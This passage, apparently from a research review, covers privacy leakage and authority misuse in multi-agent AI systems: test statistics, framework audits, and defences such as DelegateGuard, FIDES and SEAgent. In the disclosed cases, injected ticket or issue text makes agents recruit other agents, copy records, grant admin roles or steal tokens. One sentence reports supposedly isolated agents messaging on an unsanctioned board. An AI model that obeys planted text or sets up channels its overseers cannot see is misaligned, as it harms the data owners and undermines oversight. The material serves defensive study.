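The order of the runs should also be random. Ogundoyin and Ikram generated pairs of conversations that differed only in the private value, always in the same order. After five turns, a simple classifier could tell the two apart 56.6 per cent of the time without seeing the value. They could not rule out the order as the cause, so they did not count this as a leak.

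### Hubs, copied approvals and a tree with a store

Additional versions of the experiment would test explanations that earlier studies left open. For example, Abedini and colleagues showed that an attacker at the hub changes more opinions than one at a leaf, but their hub could not assign tasks. To separate the effect of position from the effect of authority, the tester could put the same compromised agent at the hub and at a leaf, with and without the authority to assign tasks, and count disclosures in each of the four conditions.

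Another arm would test false corroboration by comparing how often H releases a salary after five rewordings of a stranger's ticket with how often it does so after five independent approvals. The tester can also vary how many agents deliver these notes while keeping the number and length of the notes the same. In a star, all five notes would reach H through O, but in a complete graph three different agents could deliver them, which might make copies look more independent.

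The last arm needs more than four agents, because a tree of four is always a chain or a star. A tree of seven is enough, with an orchestrator, two team leaders and four workers, and it should be tested with and without shared memory. If distance protects secrets only when agents must repeat them, shared memory should remove most of the difference in leakage between near and distant workers. The tester has to count leaks in memory and messages together, because some leakage moved from messages into memory in Gupta and colleagues' study.

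### How detectors distort a comparison

AgentLeak's three methods of detecting leaks fail in different ways. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested them on 1,000 labelled segments of agents' records.

| Method | Leaks found (%) | Clean segments flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked strings | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Marked strings and patterns | 18.0 | 0.2 |
| Model judge | 92.6 | 6.2 |
| All three | 93.4 | 4.8 |

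The last figure seems too low. If a segment counts as a leak whenever any method flags it, adding methods cannot reduce false alarms, so the combined rate should be at least 6.2 per cent.

A marked string is strong evidence of a leak when it appears, but models rarely repeat one. El Yagoubi and colleagues found only 18 in all their results, and think models have learned to suppress such obvious markers. This is a reason to plant an ordinary-looking salary instead of random characters. Exact matching also misses values that agents garble. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, agents correctly reproduced checkable values such as names and account numbers 87 per cent of the time in AutoGen but only 26 per cent in LangGraph, so an exact-match test could make LangGraph look safer than it is.

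Pattern matching can flag harmless text, such as a ticket number in the same format as a Social Security number. A model judge can recognise paraphrases, but when real leaks are rare, its errors may outnumber them. Ogundoyin and Ikram pooled what two agents had seen and used a judge to check whether the combination revealed a value that neither agent held alone. The judge flagged 503 of 172,949 pairs (0.29 per cent), but their audit rejected all 503.

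*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the effect of such errors on a measured rate. Let θ be the true leak rate, *q*₁ the share of leaks that the detector catches and *q*₀ the share of clean cases that it correctly passes. The measured rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

If the detector is equally accurate in both topologies, its errors shrink the measured difference between their leak rates. For example, if the true rates are 25 and 18 per cent, a detector with the combined accuracy reported for AgentLeak would measure 26.95 and 20.75 per cent, reducing the gap from 7 points to 6.2.

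Unequal accuracy is worse, because it can make topologies with the same leak rate look different. Suppose a complete graph and a chain both leak 25 per cent of secrets. In the complete graph, the attacker receives each secret directly, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the leaks. In the chain, several agents reword the secret first, and the detector catches only 70 per cent. If the detector also flags 1 per cent of clean cases in both, the measured rates are 24.5 and 18.3 per cent, and the chain appears safer only because its leaks are harder to recognise.

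*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the formula to estimate the true rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This recovers 25 per cent for both topologies, but only if the tester measures the detector's accuracy separately in each one. Using the complete graph's accuracy for the chain would leave the false gap in place. Ogundoyin and Ikram calibrated their judge only on two-agent runs without an attacker, so its accuracy in larger groups is unknown. The judge caught 30 of the 32 leaks in their labelled sample, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 80 to 98 per cent.

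### How many secrets a test needs

The gap between 25 and 18 per cent is a realistic one to look for. It is close to the difference between MAMA's complete graph and its star after reweighting, for six agents running Llama. Suppose a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent secrets needed in each topology is

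*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.25 − 0.18)²,

or about 540. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. With the detector that shrinks the gap to 6.2 points, the number rises to about 740.

MAMA has 104 private items, but they come from 25 documents. If an agent reveals a child's date of birth from an adoption certificate, it may be more likely to reveal the adoption date too, so the two results are not independent. With *m* items per document and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

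1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

MAMA averages 4.16 items per document. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the factor would be about 1.95. The tester would then need about 1,050 items from 250 documents, ten times as many documents as MAMA has. Repeating each run three times, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces noise from the model's random choices but does not add documents.

Tests of language models often treat related results as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such tests, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated samples of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this error by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. A topology test should resample whole documents for the same reason. Ogundoyin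 and Ikram's study has 122,220 detection results but at most 485 independent scenarios.

Testing the same secrets in both topologies can considerably reduce the number needed. Suppose 10 per cent of secrets leak only in the denser topology and 3 per cent only in the sparser one, again a gap of 7 points. About 206 independent secrets, each tested in both topologies, would then be enough. The reduction disappears if a secret's results in the two topologies are uncorrelated.

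Ogundoyin and Ikram tested every scenario in every topology and compared the results using Cochran's Q, a test designed for such repeated measurements. They found very strong evidence that the rates for added agents differed between topologies, but Cochran's Q does not identify which topologies differ. The company's 20 arrangements form 190 pairs. If no pair truly differed, testing each pair at a 5 per cent threshold would still produce 9 or 10 false findings on average. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison in advance, such as the same star with and without M.

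### What zero leaks can rule out

A secure arrangement that produces no leaks in testing may still have a leak rate above zero. If each run leaks with probability *r*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.001. Zero leaks in 3,000 runs is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a leak rate of about one in 1,000.

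Claude Sonnet 4 had this result in OMNI-LEAK's email attack, but the 3,000 runs were ten repeats of each of 300 combinations. If repeats of a combination always gave the same result, there would be only 300 independent observations, and the limit would rise to one in 100.

Even that limit applies only to the ten attack texts that Naik and colleagues wrote. If an attacker's new texts resemble a random sample from the same source, as many as 26 per cent of them could work at least occasionally, even though all ten original texts failed. Repeating the same texts more times would not lower this figure. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would require testing about 3,000 different texts and seeing them all fail.

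## Evidence from shipped software and disclosed vulnerabilities

Most of the tests described so far used groups of agents that researchers had built for the purpose, so they do not show whether the software that companies install has the same weaknesses. Audits of code and published guidance provide some evidence, and reports of flaws in particular products provide more.

### Permission to use a tool

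Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that passes a model's requests to tools such as databases and payment services. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

He separates two checks that developers often confuse. A capability gate decides which tools an agent may call. Per-call authorisation decides whether a call with particular values is allowed for this user in this session. For example, a gate may let a support agent issue refunds, but only per-call authorisation could stop it from sending one to an attacker. Checking the format of the account number doesn't help, because the attacker's number has the right format too.

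Mellafe Zuvic recorded which checks each framework had by default. He counted per-call authorisation only if it followed fixed rules and blocked any call that failed them. All three frameworks had capability gates, but none had per-call authorisation. LangChain finds the tool that the model names and runs it with the model's values, unless a developer has added a human approval step. Stripe's toolkit limits which actions an agent can take, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote service, which may have more checks.

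He also gave LangChain a scripted request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out on a mock payment system. The script stood in for a deceived model, so the test shows what the framework does once a model has been misled, but not how often models are misled.

Mellafe Zuvic calls the frameworks confused deputies by default. That description is fair only where a developer gives an agent tools with real effects and adds no check. The developers of a general-purpose library can't know which accounts a company wants to pay, so someone at the company has to write that policy. The audit shows that developers who add no check get no protection, but it doesn't show how many developers this affects.

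Per-call authorisation fixed Quarkslab's medical assistant, but a check on the user's rights would still pass in a case like the one where the payroll manager unknowingly started a stranger's task.

### Authority passed between agents

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) studied delegation between agents in *Delegation Without Trust*. They assumed that an attacker fully controls a model's output and asked whether the surrounding software still limits what the agent can do. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen access token, an agent that gains rights its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do.

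They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the three frameworks stopped none of the four threats. MCP partly limits the use of stolen tokens, because each token works with only one server.

Dantuluri and Sundi also scored the systems against eight requirements. They scored MCP twice, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside eight other standards for identity and delegation.

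| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP, among frameworks | MCP, among standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | No | Partial | Partial |
| Rights can only shrink when passed on | No | No | No |
| Tokens useless to a thief | No | Partial | Partial |
| Short-lived tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partial | No |
| Revocation that takes effect promptly | No | Partial | No |
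| Tamper-evident log | No | No | Partial |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partial | Partial |

The two MCP columns describe the same specification but differ on three requirements, including revocation. Revocation matters because a company that discovers a compromised orchestrator has to cancel both the orchestrator's own rights and any rights the orchestrator passed to other agents. According to both columns, nothing in MCP ensures that rights shrink with each delegation.

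Dantuluri and Sundi report that a "default runtime" failed against all four threats, but they built it themselves without any of the eight protections, so its failure was inevitable. Their findings about the real frameworks are more useful because other people can check the code. Their LangGraph findings also match those of Mellafe Zuvic, who audited it too. Dantuluri and Sundi concede that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

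Neither audit examined how companies configure these products. For that, Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers. More than 40 per cent offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Some of the open servers may offer only public information, so the survey doesn't show how many expose private data.

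### Sixteen guidance documents

A security team might look to published guidance to fill these gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compares sixteen security frameworks, which are guidance documents. They include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

In the comparison, a language model proposed about 1,700 threats and a certified professional reviewed them. The results were organised into 193 items in nine categories, and each document was scored on each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

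Guidance on agents from the security organisation OWASP did best, scoring at least 2 on 65.3 per cent of the items. The worst document did so on 6.2 per cent. Across all sixteen documents, memory poisoning had the highest average score, at 1.578, and data leakage had the second lowest, at 1.340. Because the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 1.340 means that at most 34 per cent of the leakage scores were 2 or higher.

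That is weak coverage, but the average doesn't show how well the documents cover ordinary over-sharing between agents, because some of the least-covered leakage items concern unusual routes, such as a graphics processor's memory. Several of the documents also predate modern agents.

The abstract claims that no document covers a majority of any category, but this can't be right, because a document that covers 65.3 per cent of all the threats must cover at least that share of one category. One of the five threats that no document covered, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is too vague for any guidance to address specifically. The paper also states that its threats are plausible and not necessarily confirmed in any product.

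### ServiceNow's helpful agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and internal requests. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can find one another and share a task. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that an attacker could exploit this feature through text in a ticket.

Three defaults made the agents available to one another. Both language models that customers could choose supported discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were discoverable. When one agent couldn't finish a task, an orchestrator looked for a suitable teammate.

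Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator, one that read and categorised tickets and another that could read and change records. He created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. This user submitted a ticket containing instructions to copy another ticket's description into the submitted one, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agents copied the description, and the user could read it.

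By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. In AppOmni's account, both agents used the administrator's rights and differed only in their tools. The first agent's capability gate gave it no tool for changing records, but discovery let it send the request to an agent that had one. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

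The text exposed in this demonstration came from one ticket in Costello's test setup. In other tests, he got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that it is the expected result of certain default options and "isn't a bug in the AI". Customers therefore have to protect themselves. AppOmni advises them to put agents with different duties in separate teams and to require human approval for powerful actions.

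The attack works only if the tools run without such approval. AppOmni doesn't list this among the three defaults, so it is unclear whether a customer who changed no settings would have been vulnerable.

### A collaborator's account at Google

A case from 2026 involved agents that Google used to maintain its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. The kit has a public code repository where anyone can propose a change. One agent sorted these proposals and could label and comment on them. A more powerful agent ran only when a comment from a project member or other trusted contributor called it.

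*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the sorting agent posted its comments from a user account with collaborator status. A stranger could therefore hide text in a proposal to make the sorting agent call the powerful agent in a comment. The system would check the comment, correctly identify the account as a collaborator's, and start the second agent, even though the request came from the stranger.

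The second agent's access token did not let the agent change the code, but did let it edit comments and approve proposals. The agent's settings also let it run any system command, so an attacker could have used it to steal the token. Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, concluded that an attacker could rewrite a maintainer's comment and make a harmful change look approved. He tested the link between the agents in a replica of Google's repository. In the real repository, another researcher had already made the sorting agent post a marker text.

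Google hardened the repository and credited the report, but did not pay a reward. Its panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have to be tricked into merging the harmful change.

Over the weekend after the first discovery, Google added new agents with a similar weakness. One analysed issues that anyone could submit, and it could use the same collaborator account to call a second agent, which wrote code fixes and had access to the account's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. In Lisichkin's video demonstration, text in an issue led to the theft of the token. He couldn't tell from public information whether the token allowed changes to the main code or what the cloud key gave access to. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

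Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. That claim is debatable because he tested the first attack in a replica and Costello had already shown something similar in a commercial product.

### Lost sources and shared files

*The Whisper Game* (CVE Reports, 2026) explains that OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, treated messages from one agent to another as direct commands from the user. A compromised sub-agent could therefore make an agent with administrator rights run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, which rates the harm it could do, not how often attackers have used it.

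Agents can also misdirect one another through files. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Johann Rehberger reported a flaw in September 2025 through which a compromised agent could rewrite other agents' configuration. Configuration files that several agents can change are a form of shared memory, even if nobody designed them as such. Agents may also set up their own channels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026.

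### Demonstrations and breaches

A single successful demonstration proves that a product has a flaw, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. AppOmni doesn't report how many attempts Costello needed. In Lisichkin's replica, the model ignored the planted text at first and complied only after he presented the request as part of the project's rules for contributors.

Estimating how many companies lose data this way would require knowing how many use vulnerable settings, how often attackers plant text, and how often that text works. Staged attacks provide estimates only of how often the text works, and mostly for other systems.

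The published cases are also a selective sample. AppOmni promotes its own monitoring product in its report on ServiceNow, which doesn't make the finding false but gives the company a reason to publicise flaws that the product could detect. Some systems are also easier for outsiders to inspect. Lisichkin could read Google's workflows because the repository was public, whereas a company's private agents rarely get that kind of scrutiny.

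Vendors' decisions also affect the count, because a list of patched vulnerabilities could miss cases where the vendor responds by revising its documentation. ServiceNow treated the behaviour as intended and changed only its documentation. Google also revised its documentation after Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could be used to compromise a customer's cloud environment.

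Catalogues of AI incidents may list demonstrations alongside attacks that harmed someone. The OECD's monitor includes the Google case, although Lisichkin reports no theft by a real attacker. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, is more careful and labels the ServiceNow finding "risk research, not an incident report".

But a lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that none have happened. In an attack like Costello's, the log would show an administrator's agent reading one ticket and updating another, both of which the administrator is allowed to do. The clearest sign of the theft would be the copied text in the attacker's ticket, and the attacker might be the only person with a reason to look there.

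## Trials of defences

Since a leak that consists of permitted actions is hard to spot afterwards, a company has to prevent it. It can limit the authority that agents pass on, attach labels that follow sensitive data, or separate the agents and their memories. Researchers have tried each approach, and several report that no attack succeeded. Those results depend heavily on which attacks they tried and what they counted as a successful attack.

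### Authority that shrinks at each delegation

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) replaces an agent's standing access rights with a grant for the current job. A grant lists its holder, its purpose, the types of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more levels of delegation it allows. When an agent delegates part of the job, the new grant can leave out items from the old one but cannot add any. A program outside the language model checks every tool call, message, memory write and delegation against the grant. If the user cancels the job, the program also cancels every grant derived from it.

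Suppose the payroll manager in the invented company again asks O to clear the open tasks, which include the stranger's request for the finance director's pay. The grant for this job might cover tickets and replies to customers but not salaries. O would then have no authority over salaries to pass to H, so H could not open the director's record, although it could if the job were to prepare a budget. This prevents the deputy misuse that a check on the manager's own rights would miss.

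The protection depends on how narrow the grant is. If the company gave salary access to every job the manager starts, because she may see all salaries, H would still look up the figure. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by running the same 45 attacks under eleven versions of the grants. No attack succeeded with narrow grants, but 30 succeeded when one unnecessary outside web address was added to the permitted destinations. Some other mistakes blocked legitimate actions instead, and an overly broad purpose blocked all 45 of them.

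Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacks in five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. In each attack, planted text leads an agent to send data outside, give another agent more authority than it has itself, or act after the user has cancelled the job. One small open model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and another in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct implementation would block them all, because each attack requests something outside the permissions granted.

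They therefore wrote 26 more attacks with the program's rules in mind. Some of these stay within the granted authority, for example by omitting the label on secret data or by passing the secret to a colluding agent through shared memory. DelegateGuard let three of them through, all in the code review workflow, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read.

They also ran whole workflows with scripted agents in three topologies: a single worker, a chain, and a group with shared memory. The table compares DelegateGuard with four alternatives over these 450 runs.

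| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked (%) | Legitimate tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 100 |
| List of allowed destinations | 20 | 100 |
| Labels on data | 20 | 100 |
| Filter that blocks any secret data | 0 | 20 |
| DelegateGuard | 20 | 100 |

The 20 per cent figure reflects the choice of workflows, since code review is one of five and the only one with a public destination. In a separate test with a real model, DelegateGuard cut leaks from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs. All nine attacked code review runs leaked, and no others did. A company's leak rate would therefore depend on the share of its jobs that have a public destination, as all of P's do.

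A simple list of allowed destinations did equally well on this measure. In ten further cases, an agent acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all.

### Why permissions cannot protect a public page

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that their remaining leaks are unavoidable for any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and chain of grants, but ignores a message's content and size. For every destination that an active grant permits and outsiders can observe, such a monitor will allow some run that delivers secret content there (Proposition 1).

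The proof takes a harmless message that the monitor allows and replaces its text with the secret, leaving everything else unchanged. The monitor receives the same inputs as before, so it must allow this message too, and anyone watching the destination can read the secret.

"Everything else" includes the labels. If trusted software had marked P's draft as salary data, the monitor could have blocked the post without reading the text. But an agent that supplies its own labels can leave one out, as happens in some of the 26 attacks. Elsewhere, the paper states that untrusted agents cannot drop labels, so these attacks assume a weaker system than the one described. A correct label can also be too coarse. If the company publishes its total wage bill, P's grant must allow payroll data on the public page, and the monitor then cannot tell the total from the director's salary.

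A person or program therefore has to examine the post itself, as Rushby's downgrader would. This is hard to automate. The filter in the table blocked every leak but also most legitimate disclosures, because it detected protected data without determining whether the recipient was entitled to it.

Shrinking grants would also restrict a compromised O, which could not reach salaries during a job that only concerns tickets. But O runs every job, so if it held one grant for a budget and another for a public post, it could obtain the salary under the first and pass it unlabelled to P under the second. The trials do not cover this because each tested workflow had only one legitimate destination.

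No number of copied approvals in M could widen a grant, because H would no longer decide whether someone had approved a release. But the person who writes the grants might still widen one because of them.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, control where data goes after an agent has read it. Their system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft, labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result:

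{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Software outside the model stops the system from sending data to anyone who isn't a permitted recipient. It can also block important actions when untrusted text may have influenced the decision to take them.

If M kept these labels, they would stop the accidental leak in the invented company. Suppose the salary's label allows only the payroll manager and the finance director to read it. H's note keeps that label in M, and P's draft gets it when P reads the note. The software then blocks the draft from the public page, because anyone can read that page. The software would also block a paraphrase such as "well paid by the standards of the industry", because the label depends on what P has read, not on P's wording.

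The same rule produces label creep, which can do more than block publication when labels are sets of readers. Suppose P reads both the salary note and a complaint meant for support staff. If neither the payroll manager nor the director works in support, nobody may read both, so the software would refuse to send P's draft to anyone.

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how much label creep reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. In the middle column, the agent reads everything directly, so one untrusted item marks its whole context as untrusted.

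| Tasks | No defence | One label for the whole context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES reduces label creep by hiding untrusted data from the main model. For example, it stores an untrusted email under a name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the email. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools writes one, and the summary is also hidden from the main model. GPT-4o completed fewer travel tasks with FIDES, because the policies for those tasks seldom blocked anything, so hiding data had little benefit, and the model often misused the hidden data. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with FIDES, so the loss is probably smaller with current models.

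Both versions with labels stopped every attack, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Hiding data therefore made the agent more useful but not more secure. Costa and colleagues say in their introduction that hiding data without enforcing the policies reduces the agent's usefulness by only 6.3 per cent, but their GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 points.

FIDES can also let the main model see a short answer extracted from hidden data, such as yes or no. A policy may treat such an answer as low-risk because it reveals so little, but 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-number salary below 131,072 (2¹⁷). A safe policy would therefore have to limit the number of answers as well as their length.

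The trial is weaker evidence about protecting secrets than about resisting hostile instructions. FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so the results do not show how well hiding would reduce label creep from a salary note. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may also infer part of a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full noninterference would effectively forbid any public action after an agent had read something secret.

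### Asking the user

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a defence that also keeps untrusted text away from the main agent, but lets the user decide when that text may influence a sensitive action. An agent with few permissions reads the text, and the main agent receives a placeholder. Before the main agent can follow instructions in the text or use it in a sensitive tool call, the software shows the user where the text came from and asks for approval.

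In the invented company, the payroll manager would therefore see that the request for the director's pay came from a stranger's ticket. S's paraphrase had hidden this from O and H. The software would not warn her about the accidental leak, because it tracks untrusted data and the salary comes from a trusted database.

With GPT-4o on a modified version of AgentDojo, the defence reduced the share of tasks on which attacks succeeded from 81 per cent to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 81 to 62 per cent, and increased the average running time by 63 per cent and the amount of text processed by 91 per cent. On a benchmark of file-handling tasks, it more than tripled both running time and the amount of text processed.

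Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the user received a warning, whatever the user might have done next. By this measure, no attack succeeded against either their defence or an agent that asked before every tool call. The advantage of their defence was that it produced fewer warnings, 1.49 per task instead of 4.11. They also report no false alarms, by which they mean that every warning followed the rules. Someone who asked for a news summary to be emailed to a colleague would get a warning even if the news were harmless.

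### Tracing a request through several agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies flow control to groups of agents. Its system, SEAgent, labels agents, tools and databases instead of individual pieces of data. As the agents work, SEAgent records in a graph how information passes between them, and it blocks a tool call if the path to it matches a forbidden pattern. One pattern covers any path from an unverified agent to a tool that is more than mildly sensitive, however many agents lie between them.

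A demonstration of SEAgent uses a home assistant. The user installs a web search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked. The agent has no access to the lock, but it broadcasts the request, and a trusted smart-lock agent unlocks the door. A planted web page can make a search agent without hidden instructions send the same request. When SEAgent is running, its graph shows a path from the unverified agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and it blocks the call.

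Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks of this kind, so this case study is their only test of the defence against a confused deputy in a group of agents. Their attack success rates come from tests on single agents. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms in tasks with one or two tools and two (about 5 per cent) in longer tasks. The share of correct tool calls was about 4 percentage points higher with SEAgent than without it in the shortest and longest tasks, but 8 points lower in tasks with two tools.

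In additional tests on travel and mortgage tasks, with groups of nine and five agents, the groups using SEAgent completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected groups. But these tests used neither labels nor policies, so they do not show how many legitimate tasks the policies would block in a group.

The published policies would need additions to protect the director's salary. They would let H look it up, because the rule on untrusted outside text covers only actions that change something. The rule on sending out personal data covers only an email tool, so the company would have to write another rule for its public page.

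M is a harder problem because SEAgent's graph, as Ji and colleagues describe it, records that S wrote to M and that O read from it but does not connect the two events. The path from the stranger's ticket would therefore stop at M. The company could label all of M as unverified, but SEAgent would then stop any agent that had read M from using a tool that is more than mildly sensitive. This label creep across the entire store would prevent P from posting anything.

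### Separate compartments and short-lived agents

A company can instead restrict which notes in M each agent may read. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, give each user a private store and add a shared one with access rules. Every note has a permanent record of when it was written, for which user, by which agents and from which resources. When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it may read note *m* only if

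*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*).

Here *A*(*m*) is the set of agents that contributed to the note, and *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents the user may currently use. *R*(*m*) is the set of resources behind the note, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources the agent may currently open. Because the rule uses current permissions, taking away an agent's access to a database also hides old notes based on that database.

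H's note about the director comes from the salary records. P cannot read the note, whoever it is working for, because it has no access to those records. A search that ranks notes only by relevance would not protect the note, because, as *MAP-Graph* points out, a note's content does not show who may read it. *AIM* (2026) applies access rules in the index that the system searches, so another user's private notes never reach the model.

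O can't read H's note either. If the company gave O access to the salary records to solve this, O could both read every salary and assign tasks to P. The same restriction applies to a note that contains only the total wage bill, because it too comes from the salary records, so P could not read a figure the company wants to publish. Rezazadeh and colleagues let the system redact notes before storing them, but redaction would not change the list of resources a note came from.

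The design by Rezazadeh and colleagues also lets a coordinator combine the agents' answers without going through memory. If O wrote down what H had told it, the system would have to list the salary records as a source of O's note, or P could read the note. They derive their security claim from the access rule, not from staged attacks, so the claim depends on the system recording sources correctly.

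According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most current systems either let every agent read one store, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own, which prevents agents from learning from each other. The paper calls access lists for agents' notes a natural but unexplored solution, although Rezazadeh and colleagues had proposed something similar a year earlier.

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents with a memory shared by several people can give useful answers, respect access limits and forget what someone asks them to delete. These goals consistently conflicted across 91 long episodes and 2,218 checks. Deletion is especially difficult because it has to reach every copy that other agents have derived from the original, as Ding and colleagues observe. If H deleted its note, the salary could remain in O's progress report.

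Lampson's first rule for a confined program was that it must keep nothing from one job to the next, so that it can't carry a secret between them. SEAgent comes close to this by clearing each agent's context after every exchange with the user and restoring only the entries that seem relevant. This reduced the amount of text processed by 32 per cent in the travel tasks and 39 per cent in the mortgage tasks. But the simulated users had to send 17 and 11 per cent more messages, respectively, partly because the agents had forgotten earlier ones.

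The company could go further by removing M and starting a new orchestrator for each job. One orchestrator would exchange messages only with H and report the budget to the payroll manager, while another would exchange messages only with P. Information from the salary records could then reach the public page only through a person, and an attacker who compromised the budget orchestrator could not reach P. But for a post about the company's finances, the manager would have to copy the wage bill from one job to the other by hand. None of these trials tested this arrangement.

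### Attackers, topologies and failures in the trials

Deputy misuse has received far more attention than hub compromise or false corroboration. The table shows only what each trial tested, and a defence may be able to do more.

| Defence | Attacker | Topologies | Failure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | Fixed attacks, some written to exploit its rules | Three | Deputy misuse |
| FIDES | One fixed benchmark attack | Single agent | Deputy misuse |
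| Prompt Flow Integrity | Fixed benchmark attacks and new ones written by hand | One fixed pair of agents | Deputy misuse |
| SEAgent | Fixed benchmark attacks and a case study | Not compared | Deputy misuse |
| Collaborative Memory | None | Permissions varied, but not links | None; its rule limits what a deputy can read |

Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote a fixed set of attacks that exploit what the monitor does not check. They call the attacker adaptive, but it did not keep revising its attacks in response to failures. Other defences address the remaining failures more directly. Trust-adaptive weighting is meant to limit a hub's influence, and provenance-bound memory stops copied claims from gaining authority. AgentLeak's interceptor reduces exposure, whatever the cause.

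An attacker who could keep trying would probably gain less against these defences than against a model trained to refuse, because rewording an attack does not change a permission or a label. The attacker would instead look for something the rules do not cover. Ji and colleagues demonstrated such a gap in CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. The attacker's text in that message replaced the ID with another, so the agent followed the approved steps but gave access to the wrong person.

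For the invented company, the equivalent would be a grant that allows one destination too many, a mislabelled database, or a payroll manager who approves a warning without reading it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve warnings blindly for convenience, but their trial did not measure how often that happens.
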